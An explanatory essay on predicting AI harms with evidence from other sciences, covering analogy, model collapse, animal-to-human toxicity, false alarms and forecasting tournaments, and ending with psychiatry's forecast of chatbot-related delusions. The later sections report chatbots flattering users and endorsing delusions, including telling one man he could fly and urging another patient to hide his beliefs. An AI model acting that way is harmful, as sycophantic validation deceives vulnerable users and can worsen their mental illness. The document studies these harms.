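# Predicting harms from new AI behaviours with evidence from neighbouring sciences

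## What it means to forecast an AI harm from another science

Forecasting an AI harm from another science means using an established discipline's findings about people, markets or machines to predict the damage a new AI behaviour will do. People try this because more direct evidence tends to arrive late. *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on AI risk evaluation, covers design tools that help developers imagine harms, some of which search news articles or incident reports. One of them, Farsight, takes a developer's prompt and retrieves the past incidents most like it. An unreleased behaviour has no incidents to retrieve, so anyone who wants to warn about it has to reason from other evidence.

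The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard forecast an AI harm from psychiatry in August 2023, when he wrote in an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots such as ChatGPT might be risky for people prone to delusions. He had little basis for this beyond his profession and some experimenting of his own. He calls the idea a "gut feeling" in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*. *Chatbots and delusions*, a later journal article, describes the concern as speculation at the time and adds that support for it has since emerged.

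### Shared causes and mere resemblance

The source field is the established science from which someone draws a forecast about AI, in this case psychiatry. The target behaviour is the new AI behaviour whose harms the forecast concerns, in this case a chatbot's conversation with a user prone to delusions. Philosophers use almost the same vocabulary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy runs from a source domain to a target domain. The two are known to be alike in certain respects and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the strength of the argument depends largely on how the known similarities relate to the further feature.

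The similarities behind a forecast may have very little to do with the outcome it predicts. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they also have inhabitants. Nothing on his list explains why there is life on Earth. A forecast like Reid's is a surface analogy because it rests on resemblance and identifies no shared cause. Beginners in any subject are prone to relying on surface resemblance. According to The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018), novice students sort physics problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on a slope, while physicists sort them by the principle that solves them. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy by shared relations, whether or not the things related look alike.

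Mechanism transfer is a forecast that relies on the same cause operating in both the source field and the AI case. For example, the Wright–Fisher model in population genetics is a standard account of how gene variants spread and vanish. It treats each generation as a random draw, with replacement, from the one before. A variant with frequency $p$ is absent from a generation of $N$ copies with probability $(1-p)^N$, and without mutation it never comes back. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that language models follow the same basic process when each one learns from text the last one wrote, with words in place of genes. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of text. If the next training text is a million independent draws long, there is a 37% chance that the word does not appear, in which case the next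 model cannot learn it. Researchers call the resulting decay model collapse. Yoon and colleagues drew the parallel after others had seen the collapse, so it explains the collapse but did not forecast it.

Even a shared mechanism carries over only under certain circumstances, called boundary conditions. For model collapse, the obvious one is that machine-written text completely replaces the real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse occurs under pure replacement, and shows that keeping even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes earlier work in which models avoided collapse because the original data was kept, however much synthetic data was added. But when Yoon and colleagues mixed 90% real pictures into every round of training for image generators, a standard measure of distance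 from the real images still doubled within six rounds. They trace the decay to selection, a different process in genetics, because the setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely favours some kinds of image over others and steadily shifts the average away from the real images. A forecaster who picked the right science but the wrong process within it could easily have recommended too weak a remedy.

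Medicine has longer experience with both problems. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) describe a nutrition programme that cut severe malnutrition among small children by a third or more in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, while a copy in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The children's biology presumably differed very little. But families in Bangladesh often fed the extra food to other members, and the programme taught mothers in households where men did the shopping and mothers-in-law made the decisions. The paper also describes a mechanism that proved incomplete. Drugs that suppress extra heartbeats were expected to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack, but in a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those given either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2% of those on placebo.

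Establishing in advance that source and target share a mechanism seems to require the very knowledge of the target that the forecast was meant to supply. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, and he proposes comparing only the stages of the process where source and target are likely to differ. Trott retells Steel's main example in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody can ethically feed them to people to see which animal is the better guide. Biochemists found that mice detoxify the poison very effectively at one stage of metabolism, and that rats and humans do not. This identified the rat as the better guide without any human trial. An AI developer can similarly test one link of a suspected causal chain before release, which takes much less work than observing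 the harm itself.

### Analogies that predict and analogies that suggest

Only some borrowings from another science are forecasts. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, build on the philosopher Mary Hesse to separate predictive analogies from what they call generative ones. In a predictive analogy, one expects a result in a new case because it shares the properties that produce that result in another. A generative analogy yields a way of doing research. After Watson and Crick published their model of DNA, the physicist George Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and amino acids as a code-breaking problem, in which an alphabet of four letters is translated into one of twenty. The comparison gave biologists a method rather than a particular answer, and they began trying out coding schemes on computers.

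A generative analogy may or may not produce useful ideas, but it can't be right or wrong in the way a prediction can. Much of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is generative. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that they use it as a source of concepts, as a cautionary tale, and to make bold policies acceptable to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and researchers can also learn from the differences.

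Problems arise when someone treats a suggestion as a prediction after the fact. Østergaard's editorial could be read as either. He has since said that he is "quite certain" of a causal link and also that his opinion is uninteresting until researchers test it, which uses psychiatry to generate hypotheses as much as to predict. Only the predictive use can be scored for accuracy. Researchers can measure how often predictive analogies come true, and philosophers have written criteria for what makes one good.

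### Scoring a forecast

To be scoreable, a forecast has to state the behaviour, the harm, who will suffer it, how often, and by when. The blog Slate Star Codex, in a discussion of the Good Judgment Project, a research project whose forecasters had to answer in numerical probabilities, gives a model of the form: a 15% chance that the two Koreas will fight a war within ten years and that more than 1,000 people will die in it. "Chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions" names a behaviour, a harm and a group. It has no frequency and no date, so a single case would seem to confirm it and no number of uneventful years could refute it. A scoreable version might have said that by August 2025 at least one in every thousand regular users with a history of psychosis would have had a relapse that their doctors attributed to a chatbot. (The figure is invented, but a figure of some kind has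 to be there.)

Adding a probability also makes a forecast harder to check. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked who could refute a person who puts the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%. No nuclear war happened, which is consistent with both estimates. Such probabilities can be checked only across many forecasts, by seeing whether events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time.

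Each yes-or-no forecast ends in one of four ways. A hit is a harm that researchers forecast and that occurs. A miss is a harm that occurs without a forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast harm that does not occur. Correct dismissals, in which researchers judge a harm unlikely and it does not occur, are rarely written about.

Suppose a new AI behaviour has 100 possible harms, of which 10 are real. Researchers in a neighbouring science flag 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90.

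| | Harm occurs | Harm does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 hits | 18 false alarms | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 misses | 72 correct dismissals | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

These researchers caught 80% of the real harms, but only 8 of their 26 warnings (31%) were right. The warnings are still well worth having. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, is 10% here. A warning raises the probability that a harm is real from 10% to 31%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 2 in 74, or under 3%. Whether 8 correct warnings justify 18 false alarms depends on how burdensome the precautions are and how bad the harms are.

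When real harms are rarer, a smaller share of warnings is correct, even if the researchers are just as skilled. With 1,000 candidates, 10 of them real, the same researchers would again get 8 hits but 198 false alarms, and the share of correct warnings would drop to about 4%. A list of hits would not show this drop, because it would be as long as before. A pessimist who flags everything would get all 10 hits with no skill. Counting the share of all verdicts that were correct doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who never warns about anything gets 90 of the original 100 right, more than the researchers' 80.

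### Why famous hits mislead

People mostly remember the forecasts that came true. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, written for the psychology news site PsyPost, called Østergaard's hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient". That may be right, but journalists rarely go back two years later to an editorial whose fears did not come true. Ratti and Zuchowski note a similar gap in research, where failed generative analogies are rarely published because scientists move on without writing them up. Cases collected from the published record therefore include too many successes.

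The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Their evidence comes from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* adds that people who overreact to signals predict such events more often, so they are occasionally right. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the forecasters who had become famous for defying the consensus did worst over the long run, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Østergaard is a psychiatrist, not an economic forecaster,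 and the finding does not show that he has poor judgement, but it does mean that his one correct prediction is weak evidence of good judgement.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes matters worse. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, one of them a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some students read no ending, and the rest read that one of the four outcomes had happened, which was usually false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a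 second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The wider literature gives firmer support. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on the bias, with demonstrations across age groups and cultures. People can apparently correct for some of the bias when prompted. In experiments reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the actual outcome at about 59% when told to judge with hindsight, then at 49% when told to judge as if beforehand. A more reliable protection is a pre-registered forecast,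 in which the forecaster records a prediction and the rule for scoring it before the result exists.

Unlike a weather forecast, a warning about AI can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts, which makes a good forecast look like a false alarm. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) gives the example of machine-learning systems that discriminate against minorities. The damage so far has been smaller than a reader of the early research might have feared. Lazar attributes this to researchers who exposed the bias early, proposed remedies and argued against deploying the worst systems. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate what would have happened otherwise, and anyone whose forecast failed could offer the same explanation. It is credible only where someone can identify the countermeasure and show that the harm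 was worse in places without it. Forecasters can also avoid the dispute by stating at the start what will happen if nobody acts.

### The charge of speculation

Some critics would rather nobody made such forecasts, and Lazar sets out their case before answering it. They argue that warning about what powerful AI will do means partly agreeing with the companies selling it that it is powerful, which feeds the hype. Focusing on future harms may also draw attention away from present ones. Earlier forecasts of this kind also have a poor record. Writers in 2001 and 2011 argued that the internet and its recommendation algorithms would seal people into echo chambers and filter bubbles, but things turned out to be much more complicated. Lazar finds one error most telling, technological determinism, which is the belief that one can predict a technology's effects from its internal properties without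 asking what people and institutions will do with it.

In response, Lazar would limit anticipation to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the society it will enter. Within that range, he asks which features of a system would make good or bad outcomes more likely, given current institutions, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. His example is AI agents that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Large platform companies dominate the economy these agents will enter, so he expects pressure towards further concentration of power, which other forces may or may not outweigh. He says conditional claims like this cannot plausibly add to hype. That seems too confident, since a headline writer can drop the condition, but making the claims conditional does answer the charge of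 determinism.

Others want more speculation, provided it is structured. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a "speculative pathology" in which people and machines systematically write stories about failures that have not yet happened. These stories add candidate harms to the list but don't show which ones are real. If the added candidates turn out to be real less often than those already listed, they lower the base rate and make false alarms more common at any given level of skill.

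Lazar's modesty also makes his claim about hazards nearly as hard to refute as a gut feeling. A hazard makes an outcome more likely "without necessitating" it, so the claim could be true even if the outcome never occurred. For later readers to judge whether his point about agents was right, he would have to name a measure of concentration, a size of change and a year.

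## How accurate such forecasts have been outside AI

Researchers were slow to check how often forecasts by analogy come true. For *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) searched a citation index and the web and wrote to more than 800 members of two mailing lists. They found almost nothing that compared the method with any other, so they ran their own test. Forecasts that cross from one setting to another still have nothing very close to a track record. The nearest things are that test, a review of environmental false alarms, the long record of animal testing and some recent tournaments among social scientists.

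### Analogies between conflicts

Green and Armstrong suspected that people who reason by analogy find one case that suits them and stop looking. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site, although the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Asking for more cases can help a great deal. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on a team that expected to design a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. He asked a colleague to recall similar teams, and the colleague said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

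Green and Armstrong devised a five-step procedure called structured analogies. An administrator (1) writes a short, neutral description of the situation with a list of possible outcomes, and (2) recruits experts, ideally five or more, who are likely to know of similar situations. Each expert (3) describes as many analogies as come to mind, and (4) lists how each one resembles and differs from the target, scores its similarity from 0 to 10 and picks the listed outcome that best matches what happened. The administrator then (5) derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In the test, the forecast was the outcome picked for the analogy the expert had scored highest. For example, one expert considering a hostile bid for a telecoms company thought of a bank takeover (scored 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover best matched "success at or near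 the offer price", so that became the forecast.

They tried this on eight real conflicts, disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike by professional athletes and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each had three to six possible outcomes.

| Source of forecast | Forecasts | Correct (average over conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
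| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Expert had one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert had two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The experts were volunteers, and the researchers did not assign them to methods at random. Structured analogies took more effort, so fewer people replied, and those who did may have been keener or better informed. Of the 106 "unaided" forecasts, 44 came from experts who were asked for analogies but could not think of any. Counting these as unaided probably did not create the lead for structured analogies, because they were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts. The small sample of only eight conflicts is a bigger worry. Structured analogies did worse than unaided judgement on the nurses' dispute (57% against 73%), and most of the method's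 lead comes from the dam and the athletes' strike. Without those two, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 5. The 60% figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way.

Some of the smaller findings may be more useful. Specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than newer ones. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while their analogies would have given the right forecast 45% of the time. Pooling all 210 analogies, which should approximate a base rate, was 39% or 40% accurate depending on the method, worse than using each expert's closest case. Perhaps having several analogies matters mainly because it indicates that the expert knows the area.

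Even taken at face value, the 46% figure measures how often people picked the right decision in a conflict from a short list by comparing it with other conflicts. A psychiatrist's forecast about chatbots relies on a more distant comparison, and it has to predict whether a harm will happen at all.

### Alarms that critics called false

Estimating how often warnings turn out to be wrong requires a list of warnings and their outcomes. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, published in 2001, can't provide such an estimate because it covers only cases in which somebody warned of a real hazard and nobody took preventive action. Regulators call these cases false negatives, although the warnings were correct. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

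In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers, mostly critics of precaution, had described as overreactions, and checked each against the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

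| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 |
| Hazard was real in some other respect | 7 |
| Precaution would trade one risk for another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between", but their figures support the narrower claim that critics are often wrong when they call an alarm false. The 28 real risks include acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and asbestos in schools. The figure of 4 in 88 doesn't measure how often warnings fail, because a case got onto the list only if somebody had complained about it. The list therefore leaves out warnings that everyone accepts or has forgotten.

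The definition also excludes many failed forecasts. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found none, so the warning failed as a forecast, but it is not among the four because no health agency restricted the vaccine. Similarly, the supposed link between second-hand smoke and breast cancer is in the group of seven because the smoke does other damage, but a forecaster who had predicted breast cancer would get no credit for that damage.

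Requiring high confidence of no harm before calling an alarm false has an even larger effect, because evidence that something is harmless accumulates slowly. When the chapter came out, the possible link between mobile phones and brain cancer was among the 32 unsettled cases, although most reviews had found that less than ten years of use was probably not hazardous. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or genuine false alarms, 4 were false alarms, or about 13%. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56%. The authors acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

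Two of the four genuine false alarms show how an inference can fail. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and scientists identified a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle with the next due in the late 1970s, and another theory was that dangerous strains returned every sixty or seventy years. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. These were patterns in dates, with no established cause. Direct evidence about the virus was less alarming. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. The US government still vaccinated about 40 million people before it suspended the programme over a rare neurological disorder, which appeared in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated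 people and in fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what a pandemic could have done.

The saccharin alarm had a better basis, because the sweetener does cause bladder cancer in rats. The US began to require warning labels in 1977, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats appears to be irrelevant in humans. In 1977 nobody had the evidence to tell that rats, which were a good guide to aflatoxin's effects in humans, were a poor guide to saccharin's.

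### From laboratory animals to patients

Drug development is unusual because researchers make thousands of such forecasts and later learn how many were right. They give a drug to animals, record any harm, and then give it to people. The accuracy of the animal tests can be measured by their sensitivity (the share of real harms they flag) and specificity (the share of harmless cases they don't flag). The researchers in the earlier made-up example scored 80% on both (8 of 10 and 72 of 90).

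The best-known study, by Olson and colleagues in 2000, pooled data from 12 drug companies on 150 compounds and 221 toxic events in people. According to the review *Animal to human translation*, animals had shown a matching toxicity for 71% of the events when all species were counted, 63% for non-rodents alone and 43% for rodents alone. Supporters of animal testing have cited this as proof of "significant predictive power", but *Are animal models predictive for humans?* disputes that reading. The 71% is a sensitivity, because Olson's team started from harms in people and checked whether animals had shown them too. It does not measure how often animal tests give false alarms.

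False alarms can be very common even when a test catches most real hazards. The same review describes a study of 287 drug ingredients tested for cancer in rodents. The tests caught 73% of the ingredients that cause cancer in humans, but only 20% of the 161 positive results were right. These figures imply that about 44 of the ingredients (15%) were human carcinogens, and that the tests correctly cleared only about 47% of the rest. A positive test therefore raised the probability that an ingredient causes cancer in people from 15% to 20%, and a negative one lowered it to 10%.

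The likelihood ratio combines both measures. For a positive result it equals

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}},$$

or how many times more often the warning appears when the harm is real than when it is not. Multiplying the odds of harm before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. It comes to 4 in the made-up example and about 1.4 for the rodent cancer tests. A ratio of 1 means that the result is worthless, and toxicologists generally treat anything above 10 as strong.

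Liu and Fan (2026) calculated these ratios for 7,565 drugs in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*. When they grouped harms by organ system, only infections had a ratio above 10. Immune, kidney and muscle problems came next, with ratios below 5, and psychiatric and nervous-system harms had some of the lowest ratios. Psychiatric disorders made up less than 1% of the animal findings, compared with 5.4% of the human findings for conventional small-molecule drugs. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, a study of 108 cancer drugs, also lists neurological and psychiatric effects among those that animal tests predicted poorly, as might be expected given that animals cannot report symptoms such as low mood.

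The absence of harm in animals is poor evidence that a drug will be safe in humans. An industry consortium looked at 182 drugs and found that 86% of predictions of no toxicity from animal tests were correct, compared with 43% of predictions of toxicity. But if most drugs do not cause a given harm, a prediction of no harm will usually be right regardless of the animal results. Liu and Fan used a ratio that removes this effect and found values close to 1 for most organ systems, which means that finding no harm in animals barely changed the odds of harm in humans.

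More specific forecasts did much better. "Hepatotoxicity", a label for almost any liver damage, had a ratio of 2.2, while immune-mediated hepatitis had a ratio of 322. Some of the most useful warning signs did not resemble the human harm. Rats cannot vomit, but stomach inflammation in rats was a strong sign that a drug would make people vomit, with a ratio of about 30. Seizures in animals were a modest guide to seizures in people, and abnormal sensitivity to touch in monkeys was a much better one (41). Liu and Fan link these pairs to shared drug targets in the body, so they are a good example of mechanism transfer outperforming resemblance. The highest ratios need some caution because Liu and Fan searched thousands of pairs, and some of the extreme values come from few drugs. They also had to estimate how many harms were absent in both animals and people, since nobody records every effect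 that fails to appear. Drugs that badly injure animals seldom reach patients, so some of the best warnings are never scored.

### Social scientists against simple models

Many forecasts about AI draw on the social sciences, and social scientists have recently tested how accurately they forecast. In May 2020 the Forecasting Collaborative gave 86 teams of researchers 39 months of US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The teams chose which measures to forecast and predicted monthly values for the coming year. The organisers had pre-registered their scoring method and compared the forecasts with those of three simple models: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random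 steps like those in the past.

The social scientists beat all three models on one of the 12 measures, people's stated bias about gender and careers. On eight of the 12, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public who made the same forecasts. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams had more data and a shorter period to predict, and they beat all three models on five measures. Their forecasts of political polarisation had about twice the error of the straight-line forecast.

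About half the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling any data. In the first tournament, their forecasts were no better than the public's, while forecasts that used past data were more accurate than the public's. Simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams with a member who had published on the topic did slightly better, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy. The period was unusually hard to forecast because it covered the first year of the pandemic, and the data came from a single country. Still, the past is also likely to be an unreliable guide to how a new technology will affect society.

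Social scientists do better at predicting the results of experiments. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite a good guide to which treatments would have larger effects, but forecasters overestimated the size of the effects. Expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The paper recommends shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) drew on 104 papers and examined forecasts of whether published findings would replicate. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.47 for surveys and 0.54 for prediction markets, where people bet on the answer.

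A forecast can be exactly right for the wrong reason. In one study, researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world to see how many people would return them. Economists predicted a return rate of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% with $13 and 66% with $94. The real rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. Checking only the $94 wallets would have suggested that the economists understood the behaviour, but they missed its main feature, that people return more wallets when the wallets contain more money.

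Forecasts were more accurate for the experiments than in the tournaments, probably because an experiment isolates one cause, while a social trend has many, some of which nobody has thought of. There is therefore much less reason to trust a forecast that chatbots will raise the national rate of psychosis than a forecast that, in an experiment, flattery from a chatbot will make users more certain of false beliefs.

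### A starting probability for AI

None of these studies gives a base rate for AI harms. The share of warnings that come true depends on how many of the candidate harms are real. Nobody has counted that for AI, so it would be a mistake to apply the 46% from conflicts or the 43% from drug trials to a psychiatrist's warning about AI.

A likelihood ratio is safer to borrow because it does not depend directly on how common the harm is. Excluding infections, the ratios from the broad animal results above range from about 1.4 to 5. If one in ten candidate harms is real, as in the earlier example, a warning with a ratio of 1.4 would raise the probability from 10% to 13%, and one with a ratio of 5 would raise it to 36%. These increases are enough to justify running a test, but usually not enough to assume that the harm will happen. A forecast that names a specific effect and a tested mechanism could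 deserve much more weight, as the liver results suggest. If researchers in the neighbouring science have noticed nothing worrying, the probability should stay close to 10%.

This range assumes that evidence from a neighbouring science predicts harm from AI about as well as animal tests predict harm to patients. It might predict better, since psychiatrists study humans and chatbot users are human. But toxicologists have had decades to standardise their tests and check them against what happened to patients, so evidence from a neighbouring science might also predict worse than animal tests do.

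## Psychiatry and chatbot-related delusions

In the title of his August 2023 editorial, Østergaard asked whether AI chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thought the danger plausible enough to urge other clinicians to learn about the technology. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also bring hallucinations and disorganised speech.

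### What Østergaard forecast

He named one group at risk, people already prone to psychosis, and gave two reasons. Talking to a chatbot feels so much like talking to a person that users can half believe someone is there while knowing that nobody is, and he thought this tension could contribute to delusions. Hardly anyone understands how chatbots work, which also leaves plenty of room for paranoia. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, attributes the same two mechanisms to him.

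He also invented some patients as examples. One believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Another believes that the wording of its answers contains a message meant only for him. A third stays up all night working with the chatbot on a way to cut carbon emissions, believes it will save the planet, and emails it to Al Gore.

The editorial apparently gave no frequency or date and did not mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Most researchers now consider sycophancy central to the problem. Dolan's summary of the editorial does mention a chatbot that confirms far-fetched ideas. But when Østergaard proposed in 2025 that sycophancy was the likely cause, he cited an editorial from that year rather than the earlier one. Newspapers had reported the first cases by then.

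### The psychiatry behind the forecast

The vulnerability-stress model, which Zubin and Spring put forward in 1977, holds that psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. The vulnerability may come from genes, early trauma or habits of thought. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies the model to chatbots, which are available all night and can keep people from sleeping. Lonely users may also come to rely on a chatbot in place of friends who would contradict them. This is mechanism transfer, since lost sleep and isolation are harmful whatever causes them. But the model is so general that it would support a similar warning about almost any absorbing pastime. Sceptics can also use it to argue that a person already close to psychosis might well have developed it for some other reason.

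Psychiatrists also knew that the content of delusions changes with technology. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have incorporated the machines of their day into their delusions for over a century. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes more recent patients who believed that social media platforms were reading their thoughts. A forecast that some patients would have delusions about chatbots was therefore almost certain to come true, but it was of little use as a warning, because a patient who used to fear the radio and now fears ChatGPT is not necessarily any more ill.

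Work on shared delusions gives a better reason for worry. Folie à deux is a delusion that two people in close contact come to share, and Hudon and Stip suggest a digital version in which the chatbot is a passive partner. The resemblance is imperfect because a chatbot need not believe anything. Their comparison with therapy is more convincing. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist builds trust and then uses questions to help the patient test a belief against evidence, whereas a chatbot that endorses the belief does the reverse. This argument doesn't depend on the cases of 2025, so a psychiatrist who knew in 2023 that chatbots tend to agree with people could have made it then.

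### News stories and case reports

Journalists reported most of the first cases. Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT, which encouraged him to give up his medication and assured him that he could fly if he believed it completely. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, became convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. According to a summary of his case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, he had no psychiatric history, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real.

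A review by Morrin and colleagues found 17 possible cases of chatbot-related delusions in the media, none clinically validated. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Morrin concluded that chatbots can encourage delusions, but he found no evidence that they cause hallucinations or disordered thinking, and he could confirm cases only in people who were already vulnerable. He prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis".

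Publicity leads more people to report cases, so a count of news stories is a poor measure of how common the problem is. In 2025 the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen* looked for Danes with chatbot-related delusions and reported that it had found none. A reader in his twenties who had recently been psychotic then contacted the journalist. While finishing his master's thesis, with several relatives seriously ill, he had given ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. About a month later his family noticed a marked change in him. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies endorsed these ideas, connected them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He approached several politicians and was admitted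 to a closed psychiatric ward, where he kept using ChatGPT. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

This patient closely resembles the invented one who emailed Al Gore, except that he had no personal or family history of mental illness. Østergaard and another psychiatrist wrote up the case. Like the patient, they believe he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, but they concede that nobody can know. He might have fallen ill anyway, since mania often begins in a person's twenties and he was under heavy strain.

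Other published cases have more obvious alternative explanations. A 26-year-old woman who thought she could communicate with her dead brother was taking medication for depression and attention deficit disorder and had slept very little. A man in his thirties became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports that his doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause.

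### Two searches of hospital records

Case reports cannot show how many patients had no trouble. Two research teams have searched the records of whole psychiatric services, one in the Central Denmark Region and one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Østergaard led the Danish study, which Petrova (2026) describes in detail in *AI and mental health*. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the American study, which is a somewhat stronger test of the forecast because the forecaster did not take part.

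| | Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients whose records were searched | nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Patients with relevant mentions of AI | 126 | 73, all with a psychotic diagnosis |
| Chatbot use seemed to worsen delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings generated by ChatGPT. Two researchers read the 181 matching notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Worsened delusions were the most common harm. Six patients had stronger suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

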